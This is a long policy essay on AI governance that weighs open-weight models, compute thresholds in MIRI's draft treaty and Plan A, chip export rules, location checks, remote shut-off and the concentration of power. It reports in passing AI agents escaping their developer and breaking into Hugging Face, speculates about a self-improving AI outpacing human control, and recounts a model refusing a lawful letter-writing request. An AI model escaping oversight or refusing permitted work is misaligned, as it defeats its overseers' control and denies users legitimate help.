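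Wide ownership could also let AIs check one another. If thousands of organisations ran models of similar strength, a criminal's agent or an AI that had escaped its developer would keep meeting agents able to recognise and block it. Concentrating AI in a few companies doesn't remove the danger of an escape, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI. But the checking works well only if the defenders' models are varied and strong enough. If everyone relies on the same two or three open-weight models, they will share blind spots, and a company with a newer model and a million chips may overwhelm them all.

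The most persuasive part of the case concerns resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become a central one. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections that don't depend on keeping models away from people. For example, backups that a hacker can't reach still work when the hacker has the newest model. They also work against foreign governments, which would keep their AI capabilities under any restriction on open weights.

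Denying people access to an AI tool works only until someone else publishes an equivalent, and it may fail sooner. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate specialised biology tools from limited public information. AISI built the test because an agent that could do this well would undermine developers' efforts to prevent misuse by withholding the tools.

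Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI will transform society as fast as its developers predict. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but through people and organisations. Their newer essay argues that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Some evidence comes from one of their tests, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents.

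But slow organisations are also a problem for resilience. A hospital may take years to replace old equipment, while an open-weight model may catch up with the frontier in five months. A government that chose resilience over restrictions would have to pay for the work and start it well before the attacks.

Vitalik Buterin has tried to turn this approach into a programme called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people but don't give anyone much power over others. Buterin's examples include software that can be mathematically proved correct, secure and open hardware, protection against pandemics, and reliable food supplies. The name is a reply to effective accelerationism. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and that movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, debate whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress.

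### When one failure may be enough

Critics of wide access reply that for the worst harms, defenders have to succeed every time. Suppose a million people have a model that could help them cause a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63%. If only 10,000 people had such a model, the chance would be about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why wide access could be dangerous even if nearly everyone is harmless.

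The same calculation shows that resilience could reduce the risk as much as restricting access. If better vaccines and ventilation stopped 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the risk with a million users would fall from 63% to about 1%, the same as if 99% of the users had lost access. Governments can therefore use either method or both. But no pandemic defences can stop 99% of attacks yet, and researchers can't easily predict how well a defence will work against a new virus.

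Most misuse is less extreme. If criminals use AI to steal from a thousand companies, the losses will be serious, but the companies can recover, learn from the attacks and buy better protection. Society handles car theft similarly. For harms like these, the advocates of dispersal have the better argument, because the benefits to everyone else can outweigh the thefts.

A mistake with open weights is also permanent. If a company discovers that its hosted model gives dangerous advice, it can quickly add a filter and ban the people who asked for it. Once a company such as Moonshot has published a model's weights, anybody can remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the model. A developer that waits six months can still release its model, so there is a good case for waiting when nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

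However, hosting has often provided weak protection. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses despite the models' safeguards. Companies can improve their safeguards, but keeping a model's weights secret provides little safety if they don't.

### Why beliefs about superintelligence matter so much

The dangers discussed so far come from people who misuse AI. Superintelligence would increase the danger because the AI itself might be the attacker, and models run at home, a year behind the frontier, might be useless against it.

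Buterin dislikes concentrated power as much as anyone in this dispute, but he concedes that the answer depends on how capable we expect future AI to be. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses from the summer of 2026, reproduces his statement in full. If Buterin were confident that AI was a normal technology, he would side with the plan's critics. If he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, he would be closer to its supporters. He calls the plan naive, but thinks every other option would in that case be "naive squared". Because he doesn't know which is true, he favours d/acc, which is worth doing either way, though he accepts that it doesn't remove the need to choose whether to slow down.

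Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and takes superintelligence very seriously, reports a "remarkably high correlation" between rejecting the idea of superintelligence and regarding any control over compute as authoritarian. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic, describes much the same divide, with each group baffled by the other's intuitions. The writer Ramez Naam calls Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism but would reconsider given evidence that AI could improve explosively, escape control and plausibly want to do harm. Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would satisfy Naam.

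The correlation is one writer's impression, and nobody has measured it. It is also unclear which belief comes first. Mowshowitz suspects that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because they would hate what governments might do about it. Conversely, someone who already wants to restrain the technology companies has a motive to believe the most frightening forecasts.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, instead thinks people's reactions depend less on how powerful they expect AI to become than on whether they most fear AI, companies or governments. George Hotz, for example, mainly fears superintelligence in the hands of a small group. People who expect superintelligence therefore support central control mainly if they also think superintelligence would be hard for humans to control. Opposition to Plan A is much easier to predict among people who doubt that superintelligence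 will arrive, because they would see drawbacks in the plan and no benefit.

Buterin proposes that sceptics and people worried about AI agree now on a list of events, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. If enough of these events happened by a certain date, everybody would become much more open to a slowdown. Both sides could accept the deal because they disagree about whether the events will happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have already ignored many supposed warning signs. A super-pandemic is also a terrible trigger because the policy is meant to prevent one.

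### Banning new open-weight models

A government could make GPUs much less useful to their owners, without restricting the GPUs themselves, by stopping developers from publishing new models. A gaming card can't realistically train a frontier model, so its owner depends on somebody else to publish one. If developers stopped publishing, the card would still run the models its owner had already downloaded, and a clinic using one to write up its notes could continue for years. But much of the recent improvement in home AI has come from new models rather than new hardware, and that improvement would almost stop. A tenant who relied on home AI in a dispute with a landlord would fall further behind every year if the landlord's AI kept improving.

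Plan A would ban new open-weight models after 2030, although nobody would search home computers for old ones. Scott Alexander, defending the plan on Astral Codex Ten, admits that the ban is "a genuine cost to freedom".

He first suggests that the ban might not take much away. The latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies will want to give one away. Most open-weight models already come from a few Chinese companies, whose government might stop them at any time. This forecast is reasonable for the largest models, but much less convincing for the small ones that fit on a gaming card, which are far cheaper to train and which most home users would miss.

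Plan A would let a company keep its model weights secret but require it to publish the research behind them, so any other company with similar compute could build a similar model. The plan predicts that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute. If one government censored its own companies' models, people could use a foreign model.

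Alexander is less optimistic about this than his colleagues. A less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights but drop the open algorithms. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he says that in practice companies always comply when the United States demands this. Some people would get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. He adds that only technically skilled people could use open-weight models anyway, so perhaps little would be lost. But he underestimates the loss to owners. A clinic with ten suppliers is fairly safe from any one of them, but it still has to send its recordings to somebody else's data centre, and a person with one GPU could not use a published recipe to train a frontier model.

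The date of the ban also weakens the argument that it would prevent misuse. On AISI's simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 about five months after its release. Any help that open-weight models can give hackers or terrorists by 2030 will remain available, however strictly governments enforce the ban. The ban would protect people only from models considerably more dangerous than any published before then. That is a strong reason to give up new home models for someone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s, but if AI remains a normal technology, as others expect, the ban would mostly hurt people who have done nothing wrong.

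A ban that depended on test results would be easier to defend than a ban on every model from a fixed date. Governments could allow small models that add little to what criminals can already download, and forbid publishing any model that, for example, helps novices succeed in a laboratory trial far more often than the internet does. To get any warning, they would have to test the best closed models, because thousands of people may already have a copy of an open-weight model by the time it fails such a test. At the current pace, a bad result from a closed model would give governments perhaps four to seven months to act.

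## Whether controls could spare home computers and avoid surveillance

A ban on new open-weight models would not restrict the hardware people own. A limit on hardware is riskier for private owners, because it requires a performance threshold and consumer electronics keep getting faster. American export limits meant for supercomputers and AI data centres have already applied to a desktop computer and a gaming card.

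### The Power Mac and the RTX 4090

In 1999 the United States rated computers for export by how many millions of theoretical operations they could do per second. A company that wanted to sell a machine rated above 2,000 to any of about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia, first had to notify the government, which could then demand a licence. Congress had supercomputers in mind when it wrote this into law in 1997, but the Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer that Apple introduced in August 1999, was over the limit. Apple advertised this with a television commercial in which tanks surrounded the computer and a narrator said the US government had classified it as a weapon.

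The rule did little lasting harm. Americans could buy the G4 throughout. President Clinton had announced a higher limit in July, but it took effect only in early 2000 because Congress had six months to review it. By 2002 the limit was 190,000, nearly a hundred times the one that had applied to the G4.

The government restricted Nvidia's RTX 4090 more knowingly, since the card had been on sale for a year when officials wrote the export rule of October 2023. That rule sets a limit of 4,800 on a chip's total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Many chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so they get the same score either way.

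| Chip | Released | 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 142 | 2,272 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 330 | 5,280 |
| RTX 4090 D, for China | 2023 | 294 | 4,704 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 419 | 6,704 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 15,824 |

The gaming cards' figures are for their fastest 16-bit mode. Training usually needs a more precise mode that runs at half the speed, so these figures somewhat overstate the cards' training speed.

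Officials tried to spare gamers by exempting chips not designed or marketed for data centres, provided their performance score was below 4,800, and by offering a lighter procedure for gaming chips above that limit. Nvidia still stopped selling its 4090 gaming card in China and replaced it with one that scored 2% under the limit. Officials had some reason to restrict the 4090, because Chinese workshops were reportedly taking the cards apart and rebuilding them with coolers suited to AI servers.

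The table also shows how quickly a fixed limit goes out of date. A limit of 4,800 was more than twice the best gaming card's score in 2020, but well below the best card's score in 2022. If gaming cards keep improving at the pace of the past two generations, one will match an H100 between 2028 and 2033.

### What private owners could keep

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains the most detailed limit for private owners. It would let people keep chips without monitoring up to the computing power of sixteen H100s or 1,280 GB of memory, whichever they reach first. Sixteen H100s could reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the treaty's threshold for monitoring training runs, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the threshold for banning them. On the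 same assumptions, a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 would need about nine months to reach 10<sup>22</sup>.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. The difficulty of finding small clusters was another reason Scher and colleagues did not set the limit lower. They expect inspectors to find 10,000 chips in one place fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They still say the limit might have to fall to eight.

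In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, had already proposed letting people own up to eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Keeping a ninth in the same garage would be illegal. They offer this limit as a cautious guess, since nobody knows how much hardware a superintelligence would need.

Plan A, by contrast, would regulate the chips that companies buy for data centres and leave consumer hardware alone unless its production was on course to roughly double. Scott Alexander's description of the plan on Astral Codex Ten gives no minimum number of AI chips below which a buyer would not have to register.

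| Machine | H100-equivalents | Memory | MIRI's draft treaty | Yudkowsky and Soares | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | 0.4 | 32 GB | Unmonitored | Unmonitored | Unregulated, but perhaps taxed or redesigned later |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 0.1 | 128 GB | Unmonitored | Unmonitored | Probably the same as the gaming PC |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 640 GB | Unmonitored | Unmonitored, with no room for a ninth | Presumably registered and inspected |
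| University cluster of 300 H100s | 300 | 24,000 GB | Monitored, and probably moved | Monitored | Registered and inspected |

So the four-doctor clinic could keep its computer under all three proposals. The small firm with the eight-H100 server would be better off under the treaty than under Plan A, even though the treaty is much stricter about AI development.

The university would lose the most under the treaty. Its professors would still own their chips, but the chips would probably have to leave the campus within 120 days, because Scher and colleagues want clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents housed in a manageable number of monitored sites. The professors would then log in remotely, which the drafters don't consider very onerous because cloud customers already work that way. But anyone who bought hardware so that nobody could cut off their access would again be in the position of a renter.

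Some small owners could cross the treaty's limit without spending much. Eleven DGX Sparks in one room would exceed the memory limit, although they do less arithmetic than two H100s and cost about $44,000 in total at the launch price. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as about 18 H100-equivalents, so it would need monitoring despite being the same size as the server in the table. The draft also counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so the 1,700 gaming GPUs in different places that trained a model for Pluralis would apparently have been a single illegal cluster.

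The treaty also restricts new hardware more than old. It lets people keep small numbers of chips, but it requires inspectors to track every newly made AI chip until it is installed in a monitored site, and its definition of AI chips includes GPUs. Taken literally, these rules would stop anyone from buying a new graphics card for a home computer. The drafters can't have meant this, since their notes ask only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. They leave the exact definition to an annex that hasn't been written yet, so workstation owners have reason to wait for it before supporting the treaty.

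The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would hold for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve it. Right to Compute objected that American officials could lower the FLOP thresholds in Biden's order without a vote in the legislature, and under the treaty the official might not be American.

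Export limits on computers rose after 1999 as electronics improved. But a limit meant to prevent dangerous training might have to fall, because better methods let people train an equally capable model with less hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed drops threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to 0.2 of an H100 after four, equivalent to half an RTX 5090.

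The drafters accept this conclusion, writing that home computers would eventually become dangerous, that nobody knows whether governments could monitor them, and that trying to would be morally undesirable. This is one of their reasons for banning research that makes training more efficient. The treaty would therefore let people keep their gaming PCs partly by restricting researchers' freedom to publish and experiment. Private owners might accept this tradeoff, but accelerationists and civil libertarians probably wouldn't.

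### How different an AI chip is from a gaming card

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI chips are "very different from normal consumer hardware". An H100 costs $40,000, so a computer that cost less than that doesn't contain one. Price is a good test for most households, but it is less useful for judging how much a cheaper machine can do.

MIRI's supporters have sometimes exaggerated the gap between AI chips and home computers. Online material published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book described AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, but the comparison was with central processors. A critic pointed out that owners of gaming GPUs would reach the limit first. One of the treaty's drafters agreed that GPUs might be the better comparison and wrote that the best consumer cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100.

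The published specifications support the drafter. An H100 scores 2.4 times as high as an RTX 5090 on total processing performance, has 2.5 times as much memory (80 GB against 32) and reads that memory 1.9 times as fast. The largest difference is in how quickly chips can exchange data with each other. An H100 can exchange about 900 GB per second over Nvidia's special links, while an RTX 5090 has to use a computer's ordinary expansion slot, which carries about 128 GB per second in both directions combined. This sevenfold difference matters a great deal for training on thousands of chips but not at all for running a model on one.

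The same drafter expected the treaty to control desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI, and thought that losing the best consumer GPUs would be tolerable but that banning laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. People's worries about losing their graphics cards therefore have some basis.

Inspectors could still tell the two kinds of chip apart by their design. An H100 has stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, which no gaming card on sale has. Scher and colleagues think such features would make AI chips easy to recognise, even in a factory that also makes phone chips. They also write that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they base the limit for owners on total computing power.

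These two statements are compatible. A rule that covered only chips with high-bandwidth memory and fast links would spare every gaming PC today, but it would give chipmakers a reason to build powerful AI chips without those features. A rule based on computing power alone would be harder to evade, but it would eventually cover gaming cards. The best rule would probably cover only chips that are both fast and suited to working in large groups. Regulators would have to revise the list of features every few years, and they should expect Nvidia to look for ways to design around it.

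### Taxing or redesigning consumer chips

Plan A's provision for consumer hardware is based on a calculation that a frontier training run would need 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which the plan's supporters think nobody could assemble secretly. But if AI made the economy grow very quickly, factories might produce so much consumer hardware that one buyer could acquire that much computing power unnoticed.

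Alexander thinks consumer computing power would reach twice its present level in the mid-2030s without such a boom. As production approached that level, governments could cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax. They could also require chips that can't train AI, or exempt those chips from the cap. Astral Codex Ten describes the likely result as a brief tax while manufacturers redesign their products, with no licences for buyers and no limit on redesigned machines. If the boom never came, governments might not need these measures.

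The chosen level is very cautious. If the world had twice as much consumer hardware, a secret project would need 2.5 to 5% of it instead of 5 to 10%, but that share would still amount to hundreds of millions of today's devices. A threefold improvement in training methods would help the project more than doubling the hardware would. Plan A is meant to slow that kind of research, but if it failed to, a cap on phones would do little to compensate.

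Several of Alexander's readers doubted that a chip could be good at games but incapable of training AI models. Both jobs consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers in grids. Some readers thought it would be enough for manufacturers to remove the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, since a slow chip is useless for frontier training. But many games now use those circuits too, because Nvidia's cards draw them at low resolution and use a neural network to fill in the detail.

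The other method is a lock that detects forbidden work and slows it down. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't get them. It built the RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and halve its speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and in May 2022 the company NiceHash released software that bypassed it completely on most cards. AI training would also be harder to detect, because it takes many forms, while Ethereum mining was a single, well-known calculation. A lock strict enough to catch every form of training might also slow down a film editor's or a chemist's work.

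The workstation owner who replied to Alexander feared this sort of lock, which lets somebody else decide what the machine may do, more than any government register of what people own. Alexander's supporters answered that the plan restricts specialised chips and needs no software that watches the user. That answer is reasonable for data-centre chips but doesn't quite work for the redesign. The plan would require a redesign only once ordinary chips had become numerous enough to be dangerous, and by then a chip wouldn't be safe merely because it was unspecialised.

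Limiting the speed of connections between cards would be gentler. Scher and colleagues suggest slow network cables as one way to let monitored data centres run models but not train them. Gaming cards already have slow connections. If manufacturers kept them slow, most owners would never notice, and the clinic could keep running its note-taking model. But it would be a real loss for someone who wanted to train a model on twenty linked cards.

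### Inspections, drugs and the Fourth Amendment

Alexander answers the charge of surveillance mainly by comparing Plan A to the regulation of Xanax. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax have to register and admit inspectors, but a month's supply still costs about $14. On Astral Codex Ten, he guesses that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, an increase that the general fall in prices would soon offset. He also guesses that it would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of industries ranked by how annoying their regulation is. A chip expert he asked put the change at 20th to 95th.

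He acknowledges the burden on patients and doctors, which includes extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But the comparison is also awkward for him because drug regulation follows the product to the person who uses it. A pharmacy that sells Xanax has to enter the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Plan A's rules would stop at the data centre, so they would be less intrusive for ordinary people than the rules for Xanax, as long as those people didn't buy AI chips. If the best home machines came to count as AI chips, their owners would be regulated much as the patients are.

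Alexander also argues that people already accept more surveillance than Plan A proposes, since banks monitor small purchases and AI companies read worrying conversations. He notes that the plan would require consumer AI services to keep no record of what users say, which would give many people more privacy than they have now. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks they have privacy now, but it won't satisfy the workstation owner, who also objects to the existing surveillance.

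Ramez Naam made the most careful opposing case. He listed the plan's restrictions and concluded that they "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", in a passage reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He accepts that the plan's supporters mean to prevent tyranny, but says many authoritarian projects of the twentieth century also began with good intentions. He favours outside audits of AI companies and safety measures that keep power divided among private actors and governments.

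Zvi Mowshowitz replies that it is absurd to equate limits on computers with the worst governments in history. He also accuses Naam of comparing the plan with an imaginary world in which companies race ahead and nothing goes wrong. He has a point there, because a single company with superintelligence might threaten freedom more than any inspector. But he concedes that the plan has real downsides even if superintelligence is coming, and Naam can reasonably call it too dangerous before finding a better one.

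The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects homes much more strongly than data centres. Since 1972 the Supreme Court has let inspectors search licensed gun dealers' premises without a warrant, because dealers choose to enter a closely regulated business. Congress might be able to put data centres in the same category, although in 2015 the Court refused to put hotels there. But in 2001 the Court ruled that police needed a warrant even to point a heat-sensing camera at a house where they suspected someone was growing marijuana under lamps, which give off heat much as a cluster of GPUs does.

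The First Amendment is a bigger problem for the treaty than for inspections. A ban on publishing certain research would restrict speech because of its content, and courts would probably apply strict scrutiny. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research raises a milder problem, since the amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak.

How much surveillance a rule needs depends mostly on how small a cluster it covers. Satellites can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but seventeen H100s, one more than the treaty allows, draw only about 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car. To find clusters that small, Scher and colleagues would use sales records, interviews with technicians, rewards for informers, undercover sales of chips and monitoring of the repair trade. They also suggest adding location tracking to the chips'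 software and bundling it with essential security updates so that people install it. They note that this would work better on individuals than on governments.

That last suggestion is one of the worst in the document for anyone worried about home computers, because owners who wanted to avoid tracking would have to leave their machines open to hackers. A treaty meant to stop secret government projects could probably manage without it, since a few dozen chips hidden in a garage would need roughly 8 to 16 months to do even the smallest prohibited training run. Raising the limit to 300 H100s would make the treaty somewhat less safe, because that many chips could finish the run in under six weeks, but inspectors could enforce the limit without looking for computers in people's homes.

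The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* gives some support to concentrating on large sites. It predicts that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. Although home computers aren't weapons, they are also small, numerous and in places where inspectors are unwelcome.

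Plan A's supporters have been more willing than Alexander to admit that they want a larger government role. In *our response to seb krier on plan a*, which answers the charge of "central planning", one of them accepts that governments would be more involved in AI than they are now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to handle that role badly. The reply defends tradable permits as the most libertarian way to impose a limit. Permits let buyers decide who gets the chips, but the government still decides how many there are, and wealthy companies can outbid families for them.

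### Location checks and remote shut-off

Some supporters of control want to use the chips themselves for part of the inspection. In a location check, a trusted server times a chip's reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that is supposed to be near a server in Singapore would fail this test if it were in Shanghai.

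Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so the check can confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region but can't identify the building. A government could learn that a thousand chips had left Malaysia without learning which Malaysian company had used them or for what. This intrudes fairly little on a data centre, provided that nobody links the results to individual users.

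Remote shut-off gives outsiders much more power. A chip could stop on command, or it could stop by itself unless it regularly received a new permit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes modified firmware that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Permits are harder to evade, because an owner can block a command by unplugging the network cable but can't forge a permit. They are also more dangerous when they fail, because chips that nobody has misused stop working if the office that issues the permits closes, loses its keys or suffers a long power cut.

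Petrie and Aarne want a more sophisticated system, in which a separate processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. For example, it could confirm that a training run stayed below a certain number of FLOP without revealing what the model was. A sealed enclosure would protect both chips and could permanently disable the AI chip if someone tried to break in. The designs would be open so that outsiders could look for hidden ways to spy on users.

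The idea might satisfy two governments that distrust each other, but it is still mostly a plan. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with these controls built in would replace the older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer began serious work. Controls added to existing chips would arrive sooner but be easier to remove. If enough authorised parties approved, an update could change the system's rules, including who had to approve the next update. This flexibility is useful in a treaty, but it would also mean that a computer someone bought under one set of rules might later be subject to another.

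The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, would require much less. Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. Within six months of becoming law, it would require advanced chips to have location checks before export. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place, and the government would have to study stronger measures. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who supported location checks, also wanted a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

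The bill is meant to address smuggling, a serious problem for export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally. But because the bill uses the export rules' definition of advanced chips, it would also cover gaming cards above the 4,800 limit. An RTX 5090 that Nvidia shipped to a gamer in Germany would need a location check. The bill would not cover Americans who bought the card at home, though Nvidia might well find it simpler to build one version for everybody.

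Nvidia has refused to build in remote shut-off. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that any hidden control would eventually help hackers and hostile governments, and compared the proposals to the Clipper chip of the 1990s. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say so, since few customers anywhere want to buy a machine that a foreign government can stop. A few days before the post, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain whether the chips it sold in China could be tracked or switched off from abroad.

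Nvidia has been more flexible about location checks than about compulsory shut-off. In December 2025 it said it had developed software that could help data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Customers could choose whether to install it, so smugglers would simply leave it out. Still, the software suggests that location checks on data-centre chips are technically practical, and Nvidia's objection to compulsory shut-off applies much less strongly to them.

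Legislators could require location checks for chips in large data centres, exempt gaming cards by name or by design, and forbid remote shut-off in anything sold to households. Such a law would give up some control over home computers, but their owners would find the remaining controls much easier to accept. It would have to be federal, because Montana's right-to-compute act doesn't bind Congress or Nvidia.

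## Whether wider access to compute would spread power

A rule can exempt every home computer and still leave a few companies, or the governments that license them, in control of nearly all AI. Almost everyone in the dispute says they want to avoid this. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is "more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk others raise, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes how suddenly and accidentally power has concentrated in the AI industry. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the aims of Plan A.

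Some people worry most about AI companies gaining too much power. More compute generally produces better models, and better models bring in money for more compute. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) blames the resulting concentration on these incentives rather than on anyone's plan. A new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the universities behind many of the field's early discoveries can't get compute on that scale. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income, but a tiny number of people might one day control millions of superintelligent AIs that do most of the work. Scott Alexander thinks a company could dominate AI as Google dominates search, and would also collect the income that now goes to workers.

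Others fear giving the state the power to license chips. If every large user needs permission, officials can favour their friends and close a critic's data centre, even if the state owns no chips itself. The two dangers could also merge if the government took over the AI companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement expected this to happen, doubting that any government would leave superintelligence under private control once it understood the danger. The reader thought the government might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct American industry.

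### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In Meta's manifesto *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to put some people's values first. He would rather give everyone an AI agent that pursues its user's goals, so that people and businesses keep one another in check. For example, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but he expects that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has much better lawyers.

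Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and auction extra compute to those who want more. The auction weakens the lawyer example, because an insurance company could outbid the patient who is suing it and buy a thousand times as much of the AI lawyer's work. This might not matter in a simple case, where the free version might find every relevant document and precedent. But in a case with millions of documents, or in trading and hacking, more searching continues to improve the results, so the richer side would keep its advantage.

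Ellen Goodman's main objection is that Zuckerberg treats government as the only serious threat to freedom and ignores the power of whoever owns the data centres. Zuckerberg accepts that compute will always be finite, but he argues that Meta and other companies should build much more of it and commit most of it to people's own goals. As Goodman points out, the companies would still decide how to divide it, and the public would have to trust them. Zuckerberg gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and review each model release, but that power doesn't cover who gets compute, and he controls the company they oversee.

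Zuckerberg also describes a danger that could defeat his plan. He concedes that if a self-improving AI found a way to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity, it could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. It would need only about 1%, since 1% of the world's compute, used 100 times as efficiently, would count for slightly more than the other 99%. At the end of 2025 Anthropic could use about 6% of the world's compute and OpenAI more than 8%.

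Zuckerberg hopes that several laboratories will reach this point at about the same time. He also wants companies to have enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while leaving a "significant majority" for people's goals. But a majority of the chips wouldn't give people most of the effective compute if only the self-improving AI had the better methods. If those methods made it a hundred times as efficient, an AI with 10% of the chips would have about 11 times the effective compute of everyone using the other 90%. The balance Zuckerberg wants would hold only if the new methods quickly reached the agents that ordinary people use. He says competitors copy most innovations within months, and he condemns laboratories that keep powerful models to themselves, but he proposes no rule to stop them.

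### What a home computer still gives its owner

Supporters of private ownership would answer that people shouldn't depend on Meta's promises when they can own a computer. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, is sympathetic to that tradition. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he recalls that many on the American left hated the computers of the 1960s, which were huge, expensive and associated with the military. Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap machines could make computing a force for freedom, and their movement led to the Apple II. But AI has been moving into ever larger data centres, because developers make it more intelligent by using more compute, data and power. Barak worries that concentration could be the default outcome, though he doesn't think it is inevitable.

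Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, think demand may shift back towards people's own devices. Developers keep making capable models smaller, and the rush to build data centres could end like the fibre-optic cable bubble of the early 2000s. A model of any given quality keeps getting cheaper to run, which helps people with a fixed task such as writing up medical notes. But the best models can keep getting bigger at the same time, which is bad for anyone who has to compete with their owners.

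A gaming PC with an RTX 5090 has about 0.4 H100-equivalents of compute. Anthropic had 1.2 million H100-equivalents available at the end of 2025, equal to about three million such PCs. If each PC's worth of compute ran one copy of a model, Anthropic could run about three million copies of a better model than the one a household could run on its single PC.

This gap largely doesn't affect privacy. The four-doctor clinic's recordings stay in the building however many chips Anthropic has, although a much better AI might find a way to break in. The privacy of a hosted service is harder to check. Zuckerberg promises a mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information, but he also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. A company will struggle to do that for conversations it can't read.

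The clinic could also keep working if a supplier closed or cut it off. Its model would remain good enough to summarise consultations as other models improved, unless insurers started to demand something it couldn't do. A supplier couldn't make the clinic's model refuse a lawful request. Zuckerberg complains that a leading model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. A less capable model that helped would have been more useful for that letter.

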